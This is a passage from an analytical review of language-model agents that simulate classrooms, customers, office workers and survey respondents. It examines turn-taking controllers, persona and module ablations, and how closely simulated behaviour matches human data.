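The simulation matched how workers spent their time no better when it used their own descriptions of their habits than when it used a name and pronouns. Statistics brought it closer, because the program then chose activities based on how often the person had moved from one to another and what they usually did at that time of day. But with statistics alone, the simulated workers changed activity about 65 times a day, more than twice as often as the real ones, and their days varied little.

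The program had also learned from the same days it was tested on. In a smaller test, the researchers left out one day at a time and simulated it. The version with statistics alone had a divergence of 0.071, but a plain average of the person's other days did slightly better, at 0.065. The average was also wrong by 5.8 changes a day, while every simulator was wrong by at least 16.8. Someone who only wants to predict how these five people divide their time therefore doesn't need a language model. The simulation could be worthwhile if the agents also have to talk and react to each other, or if a realistic average day for the whole office is enough, for instance to plan how many meeting rooms it needs.

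### Which mismatches recur

Lack of variety is the most widespread problem, affecting simulated pupils, teachers, customers and office workers. The teachers in the network task were too uniformly good, the customers too uniformly polite, and each office worker's days too alike. More capable models don't reliably solve it. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how realistically it played a customer.

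Agents also write long messages and cooperate too much whenever their role consists of typing to someone. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), 15 trainee teachers practised on a simulated fifth-grader called Josh, and some complained that he was "talking too much". As with the customers, the likely cause is that developers train these models to give full, helpful answers.

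The trainees also complained of Josh "being too smart", which is a problem particularly for simulated learners. Simulated customers can know the order number as long as they wait for the agent to ask for it, and simulated teachers can know the answer, though they tend to do too little to make the pupil find it. Depending on the method, the simulated office workers changed activity too rarely or too often.

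A fix for one role may therefore only partly work for another. Training on real messages could make both Josh and a simulated customer write less, but Josh would still know how to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. A test that measured only the length of his messages would not detect this.

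## Who decides who speaks?

Josh, the simulated fifth-grader, talked with one trainee teacher at a time, so it was always clear whose turn came next. In a simulated class with several pupils, a helper agent often chooses the next speaker. The lesson tends to look orderly, with one person speaking at a time and somebody always ready to answer. Orderliness produced by the helper agent isn't evidence that the role agents behave like a real class.

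### How people take turns

In 1974 the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson set out rules for how people take turns in ordinary conversation. The rules apply at points where a change of speaker becomes possible, such as the end of a sentence. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, summarise them roughly as follows:

1. The current speaker may choose the next one, for example by asking, "What about you, Alice?"
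2. If the speaker chooses nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

Nobody has to run such a conversation, because people can predict when a speaker will finish. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which listeners predicted the end of a turn about 200 milliseconds before it came.

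In a lesson, the teacher usually chooses who speaks, even when pupils raise their hands. In an IRF sequence, the turn returns to her after each answer. In the human lessons that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, pupils initiated only about a tenth of their own talk, but in the Chinese lesson described earlier they initiated over a third.

An open question may also go unanswered for a while, and the teacher then has to wait, rephrase it or call on someone. In the Chinese lesson, silence or confusion took up about six of the 45 minutes. Pupils rarely share the talk equally. A few volunteer often, while others, like Carlos in the American maths class, hardly speak even when they are working hard.

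### The manager in SimClass

Zhang and colleagues saw a lesson as a group chat without a fixed workflow, so they gave SimClass a hidden manager to direct the agents. The manager runs on the same model as the role agents. It can prompt any of them to join the discussion, but it can prompt only the teacher to present a script or turn the page.

In one published example, a student types about wanting to eat steak. The Inquisitive Mind answers that a robot chef might one day cook a perfect one, and leads the conversation back to AI. The teacher then picks up the idea. The manager chose the Inquisitive Mind and then the teacher to speak, and the Inquisitive Mind's prompt already included an instruction to stay on the subject of the lesson, although the exchange looks as if a tactful classmate helped the teacher keep order. The manager also decides when the teaching assistant speaks, though the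 assistant's prompt describes it as "very careful in choosing when to speak".

Zhang and colleagues set out to learn which behaviours arise spontaneously among the agents, but they conclude that the control mechanism elicits them. The second description seems more accurate, but their experiments can't establish which is right, because none of the three versions of SimClass they compared kept the classmates and changed only the manager.

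### The gate and the willingness score in EduVerse

*EduVerse* has a scheduler that opens or closes a gate for each pupil. The gate for pupil i at time t is 1 if the scheduler gives that pupil a turn in response to the teacher or a classmate, and 0 if it doesn't. (The program may schedule things that pupils start themselves separately.) The teacher always has priority. If she asks a pupil something, the pupil answers, and the program rejects any classmate's request to chat. If only a classmate has made a request, the pupil's willingness decides:

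W = α₁P + α₂C + α₃R + α₄H + α₅S

P is how well the interaction suits the pupil's personality, C is the pupil's current confidence, R is the relevance of the request to the task, H is how often the two pupils have interacted, and S is how close they are. The weights α₁ to α₅ add up to 1. The pupil accepts if W is at least 0.6 and otherwise keeps working alone.

The main text of *EduVerse* presents the formula only as a way to think about willingness, which then guides the prompts and the scheduling. But the appendix describes a calculation in which GPT-4 scores each factor from 0 to 100 and the system sets new weights to suit the context. (W then has to be divided by 100 to match the threshold's scale.) In an invented example, one pupil whispers to a friend about basketball, and GPT-4 gives the scores in the top row.

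| | P | C | R | H | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 40 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 90 | |
| Weights that favour the task | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Weights that favour friendship | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

With the same five scores, the friend ignores the whisper under one set of weights and chats under the other. *EduVerse* doesn't describe fitting these weights to real pupils, even though the formula looks like a theory of when pupils talk to each other.

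Who answers the teacher depends on whom she names and on what each pupil plans to do, again not on the formula. The model picks each pupil's plan from a list that includes raising a hand. *EduVerse* prints nine steps from its lessons. In five, the teacher names a pupil, who stands up and answers. In three others, labelled as questioning, she names nobody, and two or three pupils stand and answer in the same step. The program lists their answers side by side, so a reader can't tell who started first or whether they talked over each other.

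The simulated teacher is also unusually dependable. When the researchers put a live person in the class, the teacher agent answered all of that person's questions and dealt with all the disruptions, whatever the seating plan. *EduVerse* treats this as a sign of robust control, but a real teacher with thirty pupils would miss some questions and some disruptions.

### Order that comes from outside

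Like CGMI's, these controllers leave little room for disorder. An agent can't call out without a turn, and it nearly always says something when the program calls on it. The rule that the first to start gets the turn has no equivalent, because nobody can start early. Smooth turn-taking may therefore be the controller's doing, since the turns would be just as smooth if the pupils were nothing like children. The Minimal-Control condition in *The PIMMUR Principles* covers instructions that push agents towards a result, but a controller can push them without any change to their instructions.

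Using a controller to allocate turns is defensible, because real classes have someone who allocates turns too. In the human lessons above, nearly nine-tenths of what pupils said was a response, so a simulation in which pupils freely negotiated every turn would be less realistic than one with a controller. EduVerse resembles a real class fairly well in this respect, since its teacher often names the next speaker aloud.

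SimClass fits it less well because its manager isn't the teacher. The manager decides when both the teacher and the pupils speak, using a complete record of what everyone has said. A real teacher chooses who speaks while she is also explaining something, and she misses some raised hands. Pupils also affect who speaks. If nobody volunteers, she has to call on someone, and that pupil may not answer.

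How much this matters depends on the use. In a SimClass course, the controller only has to keep the lesson going for the student, but a trainee teacher needs to practise deciding who speaks herself.

### Agents that choose for themselves

Liu and colleagues tried to let agents decide for themselves when to speak. They first tested whether models could predict the next speaker in real group chats, where 95 per cent of messages were open to everyone rather than addressed to a particular person. Each model received the participants' names and the last five messages. Random guessing would be right 12.7 per cent of the time.

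| Correct predictions of the next speaker | After a message to one person | After a message to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 63.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-3.5, trained on the chats | 37.8% | 15.6% |

GPT-4o predicted the next speaker well when the last message indicated who it would be (69.7 per cent correct), but no better than chance when the message left the turn open (12.1 per cent). The test used similar numbers of both kinds of message, whereas 95 per cent of messages in the real chats were open. With that mix, GPT-4o would be right only about 0.95 × 12.1 + 0.05 × 69.7 ≈ 15 per cent of the time. Another version of GPT-3.5, trained to answer "anyone" after an open message, scored 85.3 per cent on those messages, but that answer doesn't predict who will speak next.

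Liu and colleagues think open turns are hard to predict because they depend on people's unspoken thoughts. To learn about these thoughts, they had 24 people hold text chats in groups of three and then explain, message by message, why they had spoken or kept quiet. The most common consideration was whether a thought was relevant (77 mentions). People also spoke to clear up confusion, avoided repeating what someone had already said, and held back to give others room.

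The resulting system, Inner Thoughts, takes each agent through five stages:

- **Trigger.** The process starts when someone sends a message or when nobody has written for ten seconds.
- **Retrieval.** The program finds memories that resemble the latest message, and gives less weight to those the agent hasn't used recently.
- **Thought formation.** The model writes a few short thoughts, such as wondering how long Bob's hike was.
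- **Evaluation.** The model considers reasons for and against saying each thought, then rates the agent's motivation to say it from 1 to 5.
- **Participation.** The program compares the score with a threshold. If the turn is open, the agent speaks when its best thought reaches the threshold. If someone has addressed another participant, the agent interrupts only if the thought reaches a separate threshold for interruptions.

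If p(s) is the probability the model gives to rating s, and k is the number of steps since the agent last spoke, the score is

score = [1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)] × 1.02ᵏ

If the model puts equal weight on 3 and 4, for example, the score starts at 3.5. The threshold in the main test was apparently 3.95 (the article seems to swap the labels of two settings), so at that score the agent would stay silent for now.

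The factor 1.02ᵏ reflects an assumption that people want to speak more the longer they have been silent. If an agent's thoughts keep getting a rating of 3, it reaches the threshold after 14 steps. If they keep getting a rating of 1, which the article defines as a thought that a person wouldn't express even if invited to speak, the agent still reaches the threshold after 70 steps. This may be harmless in a short chat among friends, but in a long lesson it would gradually push Ema, who says nothing all day, into talking. A real shy pupil may find it harder to speak the longer she has been quiet.

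The designer still has a lot of influence over how much each agent talks. In a study with live users, Liu and colleagues changed a few settings so that one chatbot talked constantly and another spoke only when a topic strongly interested it. But the decision to speak now depends on each agent's own memories and thoughts, and agents can interrupt or stay silent.

Ten people then watched 50 pairs of simulated chats, each with four agents and 15 turns, and found the Inner Thoughts version more natural and human-like 82 per cent of the time. In the other version, a trained model predicted which agent would speak next, and that agent replied based on a persona. The versions also differed in what the agents said, and raters complained that agents in the comparison version ignored questions, so we can't tell how much of the preference came from better turn-taking. Inner Thoughts was more believable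 than a weak alternative, but the raters saw no human chats, so the result doesn't show whether its agents take turns as people do.

*Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which a model plays each participant separately and answers yes or no to whether that participant could plausibly speak next. The answer may be yes for several participants or for none, which resembles pupils raising their hands more closely than a manager's single choice does. But models may need training to make such decisions well. *When2Speak* (2026) cites a study by Bhagtani and colleagues that turned real conversations into a series of choices between speaking and staying silent, and showed that models need explicit training to take the context into account.

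### Why a good predictor can make a bad class

Fukuda and colleagues got much better predictions than Liu and colleagues. Fukuda's group used recordings of meetings in which four people play members of a design team. After each remark, models and human viewers identified whom the speaker was addressing and predicted who would speak next, and they could give more than one candidate. The scores for the next speaker cover only cases where the speaker changed.

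Twelve human viewers predicted the next speaker on 347 remarks, with an F1 score of 60.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same (57.7), and Qwen3-14B, which had only the transcript, scored higher than the people. The people were better than Gemini at judging whom a remark addressed (66.6 per cent correct against 61.4) and whether the speaker would change (75.0 against 69.8).

The comparison probably favours the models. The viewers weren't native speakers of English, they were watching a video instead of sitting at the table, and they had to remember what people had said earlier. Qwen3-14B had the earlier conversation in writing and could reason about it step by step. But the viewers could see faces and hear voices, and the model still did better without either.

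The results don't really conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. There were only four possible speakers, and about half of the remarks in the human comparison addressed one person, against 5 per cent in the chats. The models also had up to five minutes of conversation as context, instead of five messages. On a larger set of meetings, Qwen3-14B's F1 score fell from 51.1 to 36.9 without this context.

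Predicting who speaks next is different from producing a realistic distribution of turns, so such a model may not make a good controller for a simulated class. In the invented class near the start, Ana takes 12 of the 20 pupil turns, Ben 5, Chloe 2, Dev 1 and Ema none. The table compares three ways of choosing the next pupil, assuming that nothing in the conversation indicates who it will be.

| Rule | Correct predictions in the real class | Ana's share of turns if the rule runs a simulated class |
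|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most likely pupil | 60% | 100% |
| Choose at random, in proportion to the real shares | 43.5% | 60% |
| Choose at random, with equal chances | 20% | 20% |

The 43.5 per cent is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05², the chance that a speaker drawn at random from the real distribution matches the actual speaker. The most accurate predictor creates a class where only Ana talks, while the less accurate rule in the second row reproduces the real distribution. A researcher who chose the controller with the highest accuracy would therefore choose the less realistic one.

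High accuracy may also partly reflect how unevenly people talk. The human viewers found it harder to predict the next speaker during minutes when the participants shared the talk more equally (a correlation of −0.39). Qwen3-14B also uses such patterns. In one published example, its reasoning was that participant A had been leading the meeting and C hadn't said much lately, and it predicted A or B. This is sensible when predicting a recorded meeting, because C's next remark will appear in the transcript whatever the model predicts. In a simulation, the model's choice determines who speaks next, so passing over C adds to C's silence, which can become a reason to pass over C again.

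### A test that isolates the helper

Researchers could run four versions of a lesson to find out what a helper agent contributes. The three simulated versions would use the same lesson plan, language model and personas.

| Version | How a pupil gets a turn |
|---|---|
| No helper | After each turn, every pupil agent decides separately whether to speak. If two start together, the program records an overlap, and if nobody starts, it records a silence. |
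| Random helper | The program draws lots. |
| Informed helper | A manager like the one in SimClass reads the class state and chooses. |
| Real class | The teacher and pupils settle it as they normally do. |

The random helper is included because it keeps order as well as the informed one. If judges find both lessons equally realistic, they are responding to the order or to what the pupils say, and the informed helper's choice of speaker adds nothing. The version without a helper shows what the agents can manage by themselves, and the real class shows whether any difference between the versions is an improvement. CGMI compared its willingness-based choices with random ones, but not with a version without a helper or with a real class.

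Researchers should compare how often a question is followed by silence, how often pupils talk over each other, and what share of the turns the most talkative pupils take. In the invented class, Ana and Ben take 85 per cent. If each of 20 turns were assigned by lot among five pupils, the two who spoke most would typically get more than half the turns, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split, because some pupils would be drawn more often by chance. Because chance affects these shares, researchers need more than one run of each version.

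Suppose the top two pupils take 80 per cent of the turns with the informed helper and only 55 per cent without a helper. The helper is then causing the uneven talk. A game designer might not mind, but a researcher couldn't use the simulation to study why some pupils stay silent, because the immediate cause would be the helper's choices. If the figure is 80 per cent in both versions, the agents produce the unevenness without a helper, and the researcher would next need to check whether some of their personas include an instruction to be quiet.

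The researchers could then have the teacher wait longer after each question in half of the lessons, both simulated and real. The extra time may bring in real pupils who need to think before they answer. It would probably change nothing in a simulation whose manager always picks someone, because a pupil agent does no thinking between calls to the model. Agents like those in Inner Thoughts could react, since they form new thoughts after ten seconds of silence. In the real lessons, the researchers could check whether the pupils who join in are the ones who stay quiet when the teacher moves on quickly.

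## What removing personas and cognitive modules shows

Inner Thoughts gives each agent memories and private thoughts. Other systems add modules for planning, emotion or reflection, and nearly all of them use personas. Designers often justify these parts with ablations, reporting that the agents became duller, less consistent or more like one another when a part was removed. Such results are good evidence that the part affects the agents' behavior, but showing that it makes them more like people also requires a comparison with human data.

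Suppose researchers count the questions that five pupils ask in a lesson (the numbers are invented).

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ema | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real class | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulation without personas | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulation with personas | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12.4 |

The personas clearly have an effect, because without them the simulated pupils all behave alike. But they make the class less realistic on both measures. With personas, Ana asks nearly all the questions and the variance is 10.4 too high, while without them it is only 2 too low. The errors for individual pupils add up to 10 questions with personas and 6 without. A researcher who saw only the bottom two rows might conclude that personas make the class more realistic, because real pupils differ too. CGMI's comparison of lessons with and without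 personalities has no real class for the top row, and neither does EduVerse's ablation.

### Ablations judged by believability

The best-known ablation comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues ran 25 agents for two days in a simulated town called Smallville and then interviewed them. One question asked what the agent would be doing at ten the next morning. Each of 100 judges watched a replay of one agent's life, could look through its memories, and ranked five answers to each question by believability. Four answers came from versions of the agent with more or less access to its memories, and the fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

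| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 29.9 |
| Agent without reflection | 26.9 |
| Agent without reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Crowdworker playing the agent | 23.0 |
| Agent without observation, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

Each removal made the answers less believable. For example, an agent called Maria had often talked to a friend but didn't know what to give him for his birthday until she had access to reflection, when she suggested something related to his interest in mathematical music composition. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, the ratings imply that a judge would prefer the complete agent to the one without reflection about 69 per cent of the time, and to the one without any of the three about 93 per cent of the time.

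Believability was already a common measure for such agents, and it suits a town of invented characters because there are no real people's answers to compare with theirs. But the crowdworkers ranked below three of the four versions of the agent in believability, so it can't be a measure of closeness to people. The crowdworkers were, however, describing a life they had only watched, and the researchers wanted only a basic human baseline, not the best that people could do. The judges could also check the answers against the agent's memories, which favours accurate recall, although real people forget things.

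All versions shared the same two days in Smallville, and the researchers restricted the memories only for the interviews. The ablation therefore shows what reflection adds to an interview, but not how the town would have developed without it.

In *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026), a language model writes an entire life for an agent, from summaries of whole periods down to single conversations, and the agent retrieves whatever fits the situation. Tang and Guo removed these layers one at a time and used only language models to score the results. Without the detailed episodes, the agents scored lower for plausible actions and manner of speaking, and without the summaries they scored lower for consistency.

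In a separate test, a judge model tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. With GPT-5.4-Mini playing the user, the judge's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of chance when the agent had a synthetic life, and within 5 points when it had only a short profile. The published scores are consistent with a test of 51 judgments, which would make the difference about two judgments. With the same model, four other methods that expanded the short profile into a longer description did worse than the short profile alone, so adding detail about a person doesn't always make an agent more lifelike by this measure.

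### Pupils with misconceptions built in

In AgentSchool, Ye and colleagues modelled pupils' minds more explicitly, giving each pupil a network of topics with a mastery score from 0 to 1, a set of ways to reason and a list of misconceptions. In the geography lesson described earlier, they compared these structured pupils with pupils from an older role-play simulator. The mastery figures below are averages over three kinds of teacher, and the misconception figures are ranges across the same three kinds.

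| Model | Mastery, structured pupils | Mastery, older simulator | Misconceptions, structured pupils | Misconceptions, older simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 11–12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0–15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 11–20 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 18–44 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.18 | 2–11 | 2 |

The older simulator produced exactly two misconceptions in all 15 combinations of model and teacher, which can't be right for every class. The structured pupils vary more, but the comparison used no human data, so it can't show whether a real geography class would finish the lesson with 2 misconceptions, 12 or 44. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the experiment "within-simulator diagnostic validation" and writing that more misconceptions are not always better.

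The experiment also replaced the whole simulated pupil at once, so it can't separate the effect of the topic network from that of the misconception list. The researchers did vary the teacher separately. Among structured pupils, their adaptive teacher produced the highest mastery on only two of the five models.

### Rebuilding two published experiments

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) put GPT-4o agents through two published experiments with human participants, and added modules only when simpler agents failed to behave like those participants. Each module is an extra question that the model answers before it decides.

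The first experiment, by Jordan and colleagues, tests whether people trust those who punish selfishness. One player has $10 and shares none of it. An onlooker can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the onlooker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the onlooker decides how much to give back. People entrust more to onlookers who punished, and those onlookers do give back more.

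Without personas, every agent paid to punish, so there were no non-punishers to compare. With personas such as a charity director and a ruthless executive, some agents punished and others didn't. But the newcomers trusted both groups equally until the researchers added a theory of mind module, which has each agent consider what kind of person it is dealing with and how that person might respond.

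| Percentage of the money entrusted | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| To punishers | 61.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| To non-punishers | 45.5 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Standard deviation, punishers | 37.4 | 17.1 | 12.8 |

The module moved the difference more than halfway to the human figure, but it made the spread of amounts entrusted less like the human one. People entrust widely varying amounts, while the agents mostly stay near half. The same component can therefore make a simulation more useful for studying average trust but less useful for studying how people differ.

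Punishers also gave back more than non-punishers, as in the human study, and personas alone were enough to produce this difference. This result is less impressive because the persona prompt stated each agent's tendency to cooperate. An agent described as cooperative is likely to both punish selfishness and return money.

In the second experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues, groups of four play six rounds of a public goods game. Each player gets 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the four. A point in the fund returns only half a point to the player who gave it, so each player earns more by giving nothing. In one variant, players can gossip about someone to that person's next partners, and in another they can also vote to exclude someone from a round. The table gives average contributions out of a possible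 60.

| | Basic game | With gossip | With gossip and exclusion | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 | |
| Personas and theory of mind | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 7.3 |
| The same, with a strategy module | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 | 4.2 |
| The same, with an emotion module | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| Neither personas nor theory of mind | 24.5 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 6.5 |

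The agents from the first experiment contributed more when gossip was possible, as people do, but exclusion made no further difference. When the agents had the strategy module, exclusion did make a further difference, and contributions in the basic game fell from round to round, as they do among people. Adding an emotion module, which asks how the agent is feeling, made the match with human behavior worse. The last column, which is not in the article, shows that agents without personas or theory of mind came slightly closer to the human averages than agents with both, so it is hard to argue that these two modules help in this game without a strategy module.

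The success of the strategy module is partly due to its wording. It instructs agents to focus on "selfishly maximizing" their earnings and to consider whether they should become more or less cooperative as the rounds progress, given the condition they are in. These instructions come close to describing the result the researchers wanted to reproduce, which the Minimal-Control principle in *The PIMMUR Principles* is meant to prevent. The results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since both experiments were published long before the model was released. But if memorization alone explained the success, the simpler agents would probably have reproduced the results too.

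The agents with a strategy module still passed the first experiment, though Cross and colleagues hadn't designed the module for it. This partly answers the concern that researchers who keep adding modules will eventually match any result.

The study then used the agents to make two new predictions. When punishment is secret, 48.9 per cent of agents punish, compared with 64.8 per cent when it is public. A discussion before each round of the public goods game, with gossip and exclusion still allowed, raises contributions from 35.8 to 38.2. The study tested neither prediction on people. Earlier research suggests that people are more generous when others are watching, so correctly predicting that secrecy reduces punishment would be a modest success. Testing the predicted drop of 16 percentage points would be much more informative.

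### Predicting the next click

Comparing simulated actions with recorded ones is a stricter test than comparing averages. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) simulated people using a desktop computer. Its system, which runs on GPT-5.4, splits each step into noticing parts of the screen, recalling knowledge, interpreting the situation, updating states such as frustration, forming an intention and choosing an action. The system was given the screen and the preceding steps from recordings of real users, and it predicted the next action.

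COGENT got 59.8 per cent of 1,208 actions exactly right. GPT-5.4 got 53.7 per cent when prompted only to simulate a user, and 52.2 per cent as an ordinary computer-use agent. COGENT's gain over GPT-5.4 simulating a user is about 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 9), or about 73 actions.

However, COGENT calls the model several times for every action, and extra calls can improve predictions however they are organised. Chi and colleagues checked this in a second test, in which the agents carried out 43 tasks themselves. They added a version of the prompted user that proposes five actions and takes a majority vote, which uses about as much computation as COGENT. The distance between an agent's sequence of actions and a person's was 0.612 for the prompted user, 0.532 with voting and 0.511 for COGENT, compared with an average of 0.344 between two people doing the same task.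 Voting therefore achieved about four-fifths of COGENT's improvement without any cognitive modules, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. COGENT did match the overall mix of clicks, keystrokes and other actions better than the voting version. The prediction test with the 1,208 actions had no voting version, so some of COGENT's gain there may also come from the extra calls.

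Chi and colleagues then changed the modules one at a time and compared each version with the recorded actions, a kind of ablation that most simulations lack. They repeated the predictions five times, and the complete system scored slightly lower than in the main test.

| Version | Actions predicted exactly | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 57.3% | |
| No assessment of whether the last action worked | 53.6% | −3.7 |
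| No exploratory actions | 53.1% | −4.2 |
| No memory carried over between steps | 56.9% | −0.5 |
| No intermediate intentions | 58.7% | +1.4 |
| Whole screen available, not just the parts noticed | 58.3% | +0.9 |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. The loss from removing exploratory actions came from invalid outputs, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded cases with technical errors. So only the check on whether the last action had worked clearly brought behaviour closer to people's. Nearly half of the correct predictions lost without this check were about when a person decides to stop.

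Every version of the system could see up to two previous steps, so the memory test shows only that short-term notes add little when recent steps are already visible. The system also started with no long-term memories and no personal traits or states. Because those modules had no data to use, the test can't show whether long-term memory or frustration would help.

In a third test, Chi and colleagues compared the internal states from one simulation run with the effort, frustration, sleepiness and other states that 42 people reported after a series of computer tasks. The correlations between the simulated states ranked in roughly the same order as those between people's states, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but their strength was off by 0.40 on average, which is a large error for correlations. People who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the simulated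 user showed a slight tendency to switch more.

The right order may come largely from language, as Chi and colleagues suggest, since the meanings of "effort" and "mental demand" already overlap. In a demonstration, the researchers raised the agent's initial frustration, and it asked for help after one failed attempt instead of trying again. One might expect a frustrated person to do the same, but the researchers ran each condition only once and didn't compare the agent with frustrated people.

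### How much a persona should explain

Personas are the easiest part to test against people, because surveys record both people's backgrounds and their answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 facts about one participant, such as age, country, health and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, and the researchers compared each answer with the one the same participant had given.

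Their main measure is how much variation in the answers the persona accounts for, in units of human variation:

explained variation = R² × (variance of the simulated answers / variance of the human answers)

R² is the share of the variation in a set of answers that a statistical model can predict from the persona. The result is 0.192 for people, whose ratio of variances is 1, compared with 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini.

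People with the same profile give quite different answers, and the models mostly remove those differences. For example, people who care about tradition are somewhat more likely to be religious, but many are not. A model that relies too much on this clue portrays nearly all traditional people as religious. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer.

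Even if half of the variation in human answers were noise from people misreading questions or answering carelessly, the persona would explain only 0.192 / 0.5 = 0.38 of the rest, still well below the share for both models.

Running the model again doesn't restore the missing differences. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, its answers varied only 12 per cent as much as the answers of people with similar profiles. Removing parts of the persona doesn't help either. Removing the three most influential facts for each question eliminated about half of the variation that the persona explained. That would bring GPT-5-mini close to the human figure of 0.192, but only because its answers became more alike, which doesn't happen with real people.

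Suchecki and Florès tested one prompt format, which addressed the persona as a consumer and always listed the values last, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the direction of their results fits the tutoring chats that Scarlatos and colleagues used, where GPT-4.1 missed most of a student's errors even when it had a summary of that student's behaviour.

Personas still help when the aim is to match a whole population. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested six open models with and without personas on four surveys from the United States and Germany. Each persona contained five facts about a real participant. Personas consistently brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one, and the match was better on questions where people disagree than on those where they largely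 agree. Without personas, the match was better on questions where people largely agree, probably because a model's default answer tends towards the majority view.

Some of this gain could come from variety of any kind, since a model without a persona may give nearly the same answer every time. But the choice of facts also mattered, because facts that correlated with the answer in the survey data worked better than facts the language model rated as important. A designer of a simulated class could therefore use records of real pupils to find out what predicts who speaks, instead of asking a model to invent plausible characters.

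How much a persona helps also depends on the behaviour being simulated. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that background variables explained only 1.4 to 10.6 per cent of the variation in how people judged texts across ten datasets, but more than 70 per cent in an American election survey. If speaking up in class is more like judging texts than like voting, a simulation is too predictable when Samantha's introversion determines how often she speaks, even if introverts do speak less on average.

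### Staying in character

A persona can also fade during a conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested for persona drift in simulated students with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1, played the students in nine-turn conversations about a school day. After every third turn, the simulated student filled in a questionnaire about its own ADHD symptoms, and three language models rated how strongly the last three turns showed the same symptoms. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

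| Change from turn 3 to turn 9, high-symptom students | Self-description | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.1 | −4.0 |
| Conversation with fixed questions | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In open conversation, the students kept describing themselves as before, but their symptoms became less visible. Students with moderate symptoms also drifted, by 2.8 points. CGMI's memory test is similar to asking students to describe themselves, so it could miss this kind of drift.

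The students' apparent loss of character almost disappeared when they were asked fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, where attention problems tend to show. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the open conversations may have moved on to subjects where symptoms don't come up. If so, the students kept their character, and the fixed questions brought it out each time. A real student with ADHD might also seem more or less distractible depending on the subject.

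The researchers therefore separate stability from authenticity. In a parallel version of the study with simulated employees, five psychologists rated 20 written accounts of a working day. Their ratings closely matched the models' ratings, which suggests that the models apply the rating scale much as experts do. But the study has no conversations with real students who have ADHD, so a drift of 4 points could be a fault or about right. When the prompt said only "You are a student", the models gave themselves an average questionnaire score of 18.2, about the same as students with an assigned moderate level, although the raters saw few symptoms in the models' accounts of a school day. This mismatch suggests caution about the questionnaire.

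### Which parts brought behaviour closer to people's

Only some of these studies compared versions of a system with human data. In those that did, the parts had mixed effects.

| Part | Closer to people | No closer, or further away |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Distribution of survey answers, especially where people disagree; not everyone punishes selfishness | Differences between people with the same profile |
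| Theory of mind module | Greater trust in punishers | Spread of the amounts entrusted |
| Strategy module | Average contributions to a common fund in the basic game and with gossip; higher contributions when exclusion is added to gossip | Average contributions with gossip and exclusion, which stay too low |
| Emotion module | None found | Contributions to a common fund |
| Check on the last action | Next action on a computer, including when to stop | Overall mix of actions |
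| Memory carried between steps | None found | Next action on a computer |

The table omits reflection, planning and long-term memory, the modules that simulated classrooms borrow most often. The case for them still depends on how believable they make the agents. They may well matter more over a school term than over a few clicks, because an agent needs some record of the past to hold a grudge or build on last week's lesson.

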